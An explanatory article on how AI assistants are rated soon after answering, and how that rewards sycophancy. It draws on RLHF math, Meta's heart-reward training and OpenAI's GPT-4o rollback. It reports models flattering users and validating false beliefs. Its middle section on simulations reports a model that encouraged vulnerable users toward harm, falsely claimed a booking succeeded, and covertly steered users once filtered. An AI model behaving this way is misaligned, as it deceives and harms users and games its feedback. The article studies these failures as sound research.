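# Immediate approval and long-run benefit in the evaluation of AI assistants

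## How an assistant's answers are rated, and when

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn a model into an assistant through further training, in which human judgements of its answers determine which kinds of answer become more common. They also consider human reactions when deciding whether to replace an old version with a new one. Most of these judgements come within seconds of reading an answer or within days of a new version's release, usually before the people making them have used the answer.

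For many answers, an immediate rating does no harm. A corrected spreadsheet formula pleases its user at once and still works next month. Problems start when *immediate approval* (a favourable judgement given during or just after a conversation, before the user has acted on it) does not match the *long-run outcome*, which is how the user's decisions, relationships, skills or wellbeing have turned out days, weeks or months later. The standard example is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. People tend to like it at the time, and any harm to them comes later.

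Suppose a woman with €40,000 in savings wants to open a café. Her plan needs 120 paying customers a day, or one every five minutes over a ten-hour day, but she has never counted how many people walk past. She pastes the plan into an assistant and asks for an opinion. The assistant could call the concept distinctive, praise her passion and offer to draft the menu. Or it could tell her that the plan depends on reaching 120 customers, and that she should spend two weekdays counting passers-by before she signs a lease. The first answer might contain nothing false, but it would still be sycophantic, because the plan is weak and she is about to put her savings into it.

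### From one answer to a new version

The usual training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a program standing in for them, rate highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train the program on them, and finally adjust the model so that its answers get higher ratings from the program.

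Suppose a paid rater compares the two café answers. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) timed 32 professional annotators doing this kind of work. The annotators read a short conversation and two candidate answers, then chose one or declared a tie. Their median time, excluding long idle pauses, was 47 seconds when choosing the more helpful answer and 48 when choosing the more harmless one. Harder material takes longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to rank a pair of long answers to deliberately difficult queries. An annotator can read far more carefully in seven minutes, but still can't see the side street.

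Raters also work to different instructions. Some developers give them a guideline to apply, while *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) had 3,603 hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India judge solely by their own opinions, values and interests. Either way, raters don't bear the consequences of the advice or learn how it turned out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often have no preference beforehand and form one on the spot from cues in the task. Excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues expect the problem to be common where values are involved, so the figure is probably less relevant to judgments such as which of two recipes is clearer.

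The café owner herself may also rate the answer, by clicking a thumbs-up or a heart. She knows much more than the paid rater, including her savings, her street and how much she wants this. But few users click. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant received a heart. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a detailed account of how Meta tuned a product for chatting with AI characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that users tend to give their thumbs-up when a conversation closes. Companies can also infer users' reactions from their behaviour. Meta's engineers logged whether a user wrote again within ten minutes of an answer.

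No company can hire people to rate every answer that a model produces in training, so developers build a *reward model*, a model trained to predict human ratings, whose predictions then serve as the score. The common recipe gives each answer a number *r* and ties the numbers to choices by a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either one. If A leads by one point, raters should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices raters actually made. If seven raters in ten preferred the café answer that offered praise, the best fit gives it a lead of about 0.85. The calculation uses only the text of the conversation and the answer. It doesn't include the lease or the takings, because the raters didn't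 know about them either. A reward model built on clicks works in much the same way, but predicts the chance of a click.

Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to score higher. The assistant writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Han and colleagues had their model write four answers at a time, kept the best, and repeated this for roughly 10,000 rounds. Developers usually combine several scores, and the weight given to each affects the result. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3 and predicted hearts between 0 and 0.3. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A 0.85-point lead for praise does little harm in one comparison, but over thousands of updates it makes the assistant more likely to give praise in general.

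OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks a new model goes through before release: automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, and hours of conversation with experienced staff, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then runs an *A/B test*, a live experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of the model and compares their behaviour. Randomization makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. The GPT‑4o update of April 2025 went through this process, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the update resulted from focusing too much on short-term feedback.

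At Meta, Nie and colleagues typically sent 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the old, and read the results after a week. They measured how regularly users were active and how much the active users did. Another common measure is *retention*, the share of users who come back within a stated period. Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were still active between days 8 and 14 after their first day of use. For questionnaire scores, researchers often report an *effect size d*, the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.2 means the averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart.

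A week is a choice, and a company can choose differently. It can keep a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for a long time, for comparison. Or it can look for a *surrogate*, an early measurement used to predict the effect on a later outcome. (Nie and colleagues use "surrogate models" as a name for their reward models, which is a different thing.)

### The evaluation horizon

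The *evaluation horizon* is the time between an assistant's answer and the judgement or measurement used to score it. It is best measured from when the answer reaches the person who judges it. Nie and colleagues sometimes gave annotators conversations that users had held earlier, but if a transcript stops at the answer, the delay gives annotators no extra information.

The café owner can learn more about the quality of the answer as time passes. In the first minute she can tell whether it is clear, whether it addresses her plan or cafés in general, and how it makes her feel. By the end of the conversation she may have pressed for reasons, but everything she has learned since pasting in the plan comes from the assistant. Two days later she could have counted the passers-by, or shown her figures to someone who has run a café, and she might rate the same answer quite differently. A *hindsight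 rating* is a judgement made after the consequences are known or have been simulated. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* when they asked eight people to rate answers again, on average 44 hours later.

After a month, she has either signed the lease or walked away from it. After six months, she either has takings to look at or has no café. Even then, she can learn only so much from her own case, because weak plans sometimes survive on luck and she cannot know what would have happened if she had received the other answer. If she turned down the lease because of the blunt answer, its benefit is the €40,000 still in her bank account, which doesn't prompt users to go back and click a thumbs-up. Only a comparison across many users, randomly assigned to a franker or a more flattering version, could show the effect of the difference in answers.

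| Judgement | Who or what makes it | What is in view | Time after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two answers | Paid rater | The conversation so far and both answers | Under a minute for short chats; about seven minutes for long, hard answers |
| Thumbs-up or heart | User | Their own conversation and circumstances | Seconds, or the end of the conversation |
| Writing again | Server log | Whether another message arrives | Up to ten minutes |
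| Reward-model score | Program trained on ratings or clicks | The text of the conversation and the answer | At once, in imitation of a quick human judgement |
| Spot check | Developer's own staff | Their own test conversations | During or just after the conversation |
| A/B test | Analysts | Totals of clicks, choices and use | Days; one week for Nie and colleagues |
| Retention | Server log | Whether the user came back | Days 8 to 14 after first use for Han and colleagues |
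| Second rating | User | Whatever they have checked or done since | About two days for Gebreegziabher and colleagues |
| Long-run outcome | User or researchers | Decisions, relationships, skills, wellbeing | Days, weeks or months |

The evaluation horizon is different from the *optimization horizon*, which is how far ahead the consequences lie for which a model is rewarded in training. In reinforcement learning for the Meta product, Nie and colleagues held the conversation so far fixed and rewarded the model only for its next reply, but they judged each finished version on a week of use. A developer can also do the reverse, rewarding a model for how a whole conversation turns out many turns later but taking the score as soon as the conversation ends. Gebreegziabher and colleagues make the same distinction between training over many turns, which covers more of the conversation, and their own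 interest in what users do after leaving it. In practice, evaluation can still influence training. Nie and colleagues switched training algorithms partly because the new one did better in a week-long test, so a week of engagement affected later models through the engineers' choices.

The length of a conversation is separate from the horizon of the judgement. If someone talks to an assistant for three hours about a divorce and rates the last reply on closing the window, the horizon is seconds. A one-line answer about a mole on the skin has a horizon of weeks if the person judges it after the biopsy.

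Collecting ratings later does not guarantee a better measure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs of answers, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The researchers had given them no new information about the answers, so the changes seem to reflect inconsistency more than reconsideration. Any experiment that compares late ratings with early ones has to account for this inconsistency before attributing differences to hindsight.

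Retention can mislead in a different way. If the café owner returns on day 12, the log records her as retained whether she wants a logo or a way out of her lease. If a better answer had led her to count the passers-by and drop the plan, she might have had no reason to return, and the log would have recorded her as lost. One of the most useful checks on the praising answer can be done immediately. Anyone can divide ten hours by 120 customers and see that the plan needs a sale every five minutes, all day, which the answer never mentioned.

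## What a rating given on the spot rewards

The café owner can check the arithmetic in her plan at once, but not the number of passers-by. When she rates the assistant's answer, she has to go by how clear and informed it sounds and whether it fits what she already believes. Praise fits easily, since she would hardly have written the plan if she thought it was bad. An assistant that candidly points out the plan's flaws has to change her mind, using reasons that she can't verify yet either.

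Praise is also usually more pleasant to read than criticism. A paid rater can't see the side street any better than she can, but the café being praised isn't his, so he lacks this second reason to favour the flattering answer. If both reasons matter, users' own ratings should favour agreement more than paid raters' choices do, at least on personal subjects.

### Few people click, and they choose when

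Users of some other products rate them only a little more often than users of Meta's assistant give it hearts. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), software developers using a tool called Cider Chat clicked a thumb on about 0.6% of turns. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), people who uploaded research papers to a public reviewing tool upvoted 1.5% of its comments and downvoted 1.0%.

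A large company can work with low feedback rates, because a thousandth of a billion messages is still a million clicks. But users decide when to click. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) treats the observed thumbs-up rate as the share of answers that are good multiplied by the chance that a user who got a good answer clicks. A 5% thumbs-up rate could mean that about 71% of answers were good and satisfied users clicked 7% of the time, or that only about 29% were good and satisfied users clicked 17% of the time. The count of thumbs-up alone can't distinguish the two.

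Here is how this could favour praise, with invented numbers. A praising version and a candid version each have 10,000 users and satisfy 7,000 of them. For both versions, 1% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Among satisfied users, 2% click thumbs-up for the praising version, whose answers delight them, and 1% for the candid version, whose answers are useful but deflating. The praising version then collects 140 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, and the candid version 70 and 30. Approval is 82% for the praising version and 70% for the candid one, although both satisfied the same number of people.

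Feedback can also skew negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined users' follow-up messages and found that negative feedback was common and positive feedback was rare. This isn't surprising, since people write back when something needs fixing and otherwise close the window. Neither clicked ratings nor written complaints will identify users who were satisfied with bad advice.

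### What raters prefer when they must choose

Paid comparisons avoid this problem, because the rater has to judge every pair. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT‑4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature shifted the choice when the others stayed equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data, so the features seem to capture most of what such a reward model learns.

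No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

The same researchers then compared three answers to each of 266 popular misconceptions: a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model that Anthropic had used for its Claude 2 assistant scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They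 probably made errors because they couldn't tell who was right. Hurt pride can't explain the errors, since the crowdworkers were judging answers to somebody else's mistake.

A common reading of results like these is that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, object that agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. They had a language model grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, and applied this to three datasets:

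| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowdworkers, as if the request were their own | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors voting on answers to their own questions | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The remaining pairs were ties, the most common result in every dataset. The gaps were often largest where the user had made a valid claim.

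These findings conflict less with the older study than they seem to. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the pairs in the Anthropic data, which is roughly in line with the 6-point edge of 2023, although the two measures differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that the agreeing answer often deserved to win. They also point out that if most users in a dataset happen to be right, annotators can reward agreement for good reasons, and the model may still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

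The exceptions involve users' invalid claims about morals or relationships, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Suppose a man has stopped speaking to his sister over a trivial remark and wants to hear that he was right. Arena voters apparently liked answers that told such users they were right, while Community Alignment's annotators, from five countries, slightly disliked them. This fits the idea that flattery works best on the person flattered, because only the Arena voters were asking on their own behalf. But the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and models, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

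### A small gap in approval, a large change in behaviour

A short calculation shows how far training can amplify a preference of a few points. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people who rate the café answers give praise a thumbs-up 80% of the time and candour 65% of the time. Take as the reward the *log-odds* of a thumbs-up, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of a thumbs-up divided by the chance of a thumbs-down:

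reward for praise = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

reward for candour = ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62

The gap is 0.77. Training doesn't necessarily make the assistant give the higher-scoring answer every time, because developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the best achievable policy (the model's probabilities of giving each answer) has a simple form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / 0.5)

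The 0.5 sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller number lets the model move further from its starting point. If the starting model praises weak plans half the time, praise gets a weight of 0.5 × 16.0 = 8.0 and candour a weight of 0.5 × 3.45 = 1.72. Praise therefore makes up 8.0 / 9.72, or 82%, of the total, and candour makes up 18%.

| Penalty strength | Share of answers that praise | Average thumbs-up rate |
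|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 72.5% |
| 1 | 68% | 75.2% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 77.3% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 79.3% |

At a strength of 0.5, average approval rises by less than five points, but the share of weak plans that the assistant praises rises from half to more than four in five. A developer who watches only average approval sees a modest improvement and misses the increase in praise for weak plans.

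*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this standard formula to work out when training makes a model agree more with false beliefs. (The paper uses the inverse of the penalty, so a divisor of 0.5 becomes a pressure of 2.) This happens when agreeing answers tend to carry more of the exponential weight, exp(reward / 0.5), than correcting ones. Under gentle training, that depends on whether agreement gets a higher reward on average. Under hard training, the average can mislead, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards may outweigh many mediocre ones.

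The starting model also matters. If it praises weak plans only 1% of the time, the same rewards and penalty raise that to about 4.5%. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift approaches zero as the starting model's confidence in its answer approaches certainty. In their experiments, rewards favoured agreement on a fair share of prompts, and whether they did predicted which way the model's behaviour moved.

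The 82% is not a forecast for any real assistant, because real training may stop well short of the formula's optimum and praise competes with other things that the reward model scores. The result also depends on the scale of the reward. With the raw chances of 0.80 and 0.65 in place of the log-odds, the same formula gives a split of 57 to 43. A smaller gap than the invented one would still produce the effect. An answer that wins 56% of comparisons, about the most that any single feature achieved in the 2023 study, would go from half of all answers to 62% at the same penalty strength.

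### Hearts at Meta

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards for the GPT‑4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Han and colleagues at Meta have described similar training in more detail. They trained a reward model for heart reactions, called P[Love], on a million conversations, and oversampled the rare hearts until they made up a tenth of the examples. Given one answer with a heart and one without, P[Love] scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier model versions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with live changes in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

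Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to P[Love]. They tested each on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on a test set | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
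| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain was small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128, and the helpfulness score fell by about 16%. With the smaller weight, it fell by less than 5%, which Han and colleagues considered a healthy balance. They also found a tradeoff between hearts and safety, partly because users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even a justified one.

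The tone changed most visibly. Answers became more positive and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, and the version with the highest weight began to end conversations that users hadn't finished, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on hearts made the model more likely to produce whatever tends to come just before one, whether or not it flattered or helped the user.

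One reason for choosing hearts was their link to later behaviour. Han and colleagues used a regression to test whether a user's first-day reactions predicted retention in days 8 to 14. A 10-point increase in a user's heart ratio went with 8% higher odds of staying, equivalent to a return rate of about 52% rather than 50%. The corresponding figures were 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

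These are correlations between users, and people who give hearts on their first day may have been more likely to return whatever the assistant said. The paper gives no retention figures for the three versions in the live test, so it doesn't show whether the extra hearts brought anyone back. Once a model has learned to collect hearts by saying goodbye, the link the researchers measured between hearts and retention may no longer hold. The loss in helpfulness needs the same caution, because that score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' quick comparisons and so also reflects immediate approval.

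Han and colleagues nevertheless make a serious case for using hearts. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so training on their judgements pushes the assistant towards the researchers' idea of a good answer. Users have their own goals and circumstances, which an annotator can only guess at. Someone who wants encouragement after a bad day may judge a reply better than an annotator following guidelines could. Han and colleagues don't claim that a heart measures true satisfaction, and they advise companies to use P[Love] only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They also suggest counting a predicted heart only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness, which might stop most of the needless goodbyes.

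As an argument about who should judge, this is persuasive, but it doesn't deal with when they should judge.

### A susceptible two per cent

The changes Meta's researchers noticed were visible across many conversations, but a model could also learn to behave badly with only the few users who reward it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which this happened. One language model played the assistant, others played users who approved or disapproved of its answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the assistant on this feedback. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drugs or violence. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers had described as gullible or overdependent, approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give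 in.

Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the trained model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It picked up on cues in what it had been told about each user, even when the word "gullible" didn't appear there. The model did no worse than before training on the sycophancy tests that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023. This makes sense because if an assistant goes from never flattering one user in fifty to always flattering that user, its score on a cross-section of users changes by at most two percentage points.

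One safeguard is to have another model remove conversations in which the assistant behaved badly from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried this in a setting where the assistant had to book tickets with a tool that didn't work. Without the filter, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Filtering stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to nudge people out of making the trip instead, which was harder to detect. Filtering worked better in some other settings. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when three quarters of the training data was safety data.

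These results depend on simulated users whom the researchers set up to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but it can't show how many there are. Williams and colleagues think that at least a small minority of real people would give this kind of feedback, partly because users can be short-sighted and may click thumbs-up before the harm appears.

Later work with real users has found milder effects. Han and colleagues reported cheerfulness and premature goodbyes rather than encouragement of drug use. However, they broke down their results by topic, which wouldn't reveal a small group of users whom the model treated differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models can adapt their agreement to a person without training on that person's clicks. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised the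 rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, so part of the effect seems to come from personal material in general. Neither result shows that a deployed assistant singles out gullible users.

### Ratings from people who had already acted

The most direct evidence on real users comes from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for the risk that users might be left with false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the assistant, or let it make personal decisions, for instance by asking for a break-up message word for word. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript usually shows only that harm could follow.

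Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and usually involved an assistant validating what the user already thought. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. The researchers point out that at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

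The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across topics, so it isn't just that people who talk about their relationships rate more generously than programmers do.

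In some conversations, the risk had already become actual harm. For example, some users sent a message the assistant had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. The share of thumbs-up was well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that weren't really theirs, but it was still above average when they had taken on a false belief. Most users with a false belief kept believing it, including some who had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

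The low ratings are partly due to the method. The researchers often identified bad outcomes by the regret users expressed, and someone who has just told an assistant that it made her do something stupid is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Still, users who realised that something had gone wrong rated the conversation badly, while those who had acted on a false belief without realising it remained pleased. Collecting ratings later would therefore correct them only if users discovered the problem in the meantime.

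The data has other limits. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, so nobody can tell which answer earned it. Users chose whether to rate, and those who did may differ from other users in ways that matter here. The data also doesn't show how the same users would have rated a franker assistant. Sharma and colleagues also mention that people may have a robust wish to defer, which is unrelated to short-sightedness.

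Companies can train on a reward model instead of raw clicks, so the researchers also tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large batches of them. The share of winning answers that took over the user's judgement changed little as the batches grew, whereas it should have risen if the reward model favoured such answers and fallen if it opposed them.

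This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, though the prompts were artificial and the grader sometimes gave apparently equivalent answers different labels. It is also a weak safeguard because, judging by this test, an assistant that writes people's break-up messages for them would still do so about as often after its developers selected its answers with this reward model.

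## What a short live experiment can show: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April 2025 update to GPT‑4o did well in its live test, where OpenAI counted the same kind of click it had used in training. But the update flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it. The company published two explanations, which differ on whether the cause was short-term feedback or a failure to measure sycophancy.

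### From candidate to rollback

GPT‑4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI often builds its updates by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. The changes in this update included new ways of using feedback, memory (ChatGPT's use of earlier conversations) and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

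An example with invented numbers shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the main reward scores the candid café answer 0.4 points above the praising one, while the thumbs reward scores the praising answer 0.77 points higher, as in the earlier calculation. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and the thumbs reward 20%, the candid answer's combined score is higher by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.17. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the praising answer's is higher by 0.07. Each reward still scores the two answers as before, but training now pushes the model towards praise.

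*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a fuller account of the testing, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. The version that stood out was called HH internally. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

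A member of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH felt off. The article describes it as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's account is milder. It wrote that some testers felt the model was "slightly off", that others worried more about tone and style, and that nobody had explicitly made sycophancy part of the hands-on testing. The difference matters because a vague unease is much easier to overrule than a specific complaint about flattery. The automated tests generally looked good, the users in the live test seemed happy, and the company decided to launch.

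The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) quotes a Monday post by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, saying that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI doesn't list this among the causes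 in either of its posts. If he was right, part of the flattery came from a few lines of text rather than from training. OpenAI also hasn't said whether the users in the live test had the same instructions, so they may have tried a somewhat different product from everyone else.

### Whether more time would have helped

In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback and said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

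As an account of the training, this is plausible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own teams, when they took HH apart, concluded that they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. (The first post describes thumbs as something OpenAI routinely uses to shape its models, while the second calls the thumbs reward an addition. If earlier models had learned from thumbs without becoming this sycophantic, the amount of weight probably mattered more than the use of thumbs as such.)

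The short length of the live test is not a fully convincing explanation for why it missed the problem. The public noticed the flattery within two days of the release, so detecting it didn't require weeks of testing. OpenAI also measured whether users returned daily, which takes at least a few days, and the update did well on that too, though people can return for bad reasons. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how long the test ran or how many people took part, so it is hard to be confident that the length was to blame.

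In its second explanation, on 2 May, OpenAI put more emphasis on what it had failed to measure. Its release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company wrote that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show how sycophantic the model was. A developer can test for sycophancy in an afternoon by giving the old and new models the same few hundred weak business plans and counting how often each one praises them.

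Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and members of OpenAI's own model-behaviour team had called removing sycophancy a priority in a February 2025 interview. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, writes that OpenAI hadn't run the right tests and so didn't know that the model was breaking the company's own rules against flattery. He also asks what those tests would have shown, though a poor score on one more test might not have outweighed favourable results with users.

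Search engines had run into the same difficulty years before. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe a bug that gave some users of Microsoft's Bing very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and found the advertisements more useful than the results. These were two of Bing's main measures, so the bug looked like an improvement, though anyone who read the search results could tell they were bad. The researchers recommended counting sessions per user instead, on the assumption that satisfied users come back more often. That was sensible for Bing, but HH won on a very similar measure, so the remedy wouldn't have stopped it.

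The release also reached far more people than the test. If one user in 20,000 were annoyed enough by flattery to post about it (an invented figure), a test with 20,000 users would produce about one post, and a release to 500 million would produce about 25,000. People in a live test usually don't know they have a new version, so they may attribute an odd answer to chance. After the release, everybody had the same model and could compare screenshots.

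The complaints don't prove that the live test was wrong about the average user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, but they may have been a small share of all users. If 95% of users mildly enjoyed the praise and 5% couldn't stand it, both the test result and the complaints would reflect what users thought. Ratings from the days after the release could settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

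Short-term feedback seems to explain why the model became sycophantic, but the missing measurement seems to better explain why OpenAI released it anyway. A longer test that counted the same clicks and visits might well have picked HH again. OpenAI's own testers had also given it the relevant information before launch. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert is rather forgiving about this. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and points out that models often feel odd during development and that it is hard to work out what is wrong with them. If a company held back every model that someone on the staff found slightly off, it might never release one.

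The version before HH makes a stronger case for longer tests. OpenAI had released it in late March under the internal name GG, and it was sycophantic too. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* mentions Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes about ChatGPT's relentless cheer, and Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025) reported the complaint on 21 April, three days before the HH rollout began. GG's flattery was milder, and irritation seems to have built up over weeks without forcing a withdrawal. Altman's apology covered "the last couple of" updates, but OpenAI made GG the default again because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

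GG also shows a weakness of A/B tests, which measure only the difference between two versions. If the comparison group had GG, as seems likely, HH was compared with a model that already flattered people. Over a series of such tests, an assistant could gradually become more sycophantic without any one step looking alarming.

Future flattery may also be harder to spot. An expert quoted in Fortune (Goldman, 2025) warned that training a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". Users would then have few clear examples to share in screenshots. Praise for the café plan would be measured and include sensible caveats, and the owner might take months to find out that it was unjustified.

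### Effects that change during a test

Researchers who run experiments on websites have long known that a change can have a different effect on its first day than it does a month later. A *novelty effect* is a burst of interest that fades as people get used to something new. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Microsoft's MSN homepage, where a test version replaced the Outlook.com button with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%, even though that button hadn't changed. The gain on the Mail button shrank rapidly day by day. The researchers think people clicked expecting their usual inbox, tried the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked, and eventually gave up. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying more people.

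With a *primacy effect*, by contrast, a change does badly at first because people are used to the old version, then improves as they learn the new one. A franker assistant could plausibly follow this pattern. A user may dislike its first criticism of a business plan, but after a month may value its praise more because it is rare. Such an assistant would lose a one-week test, which would end before the user came to value that praise.

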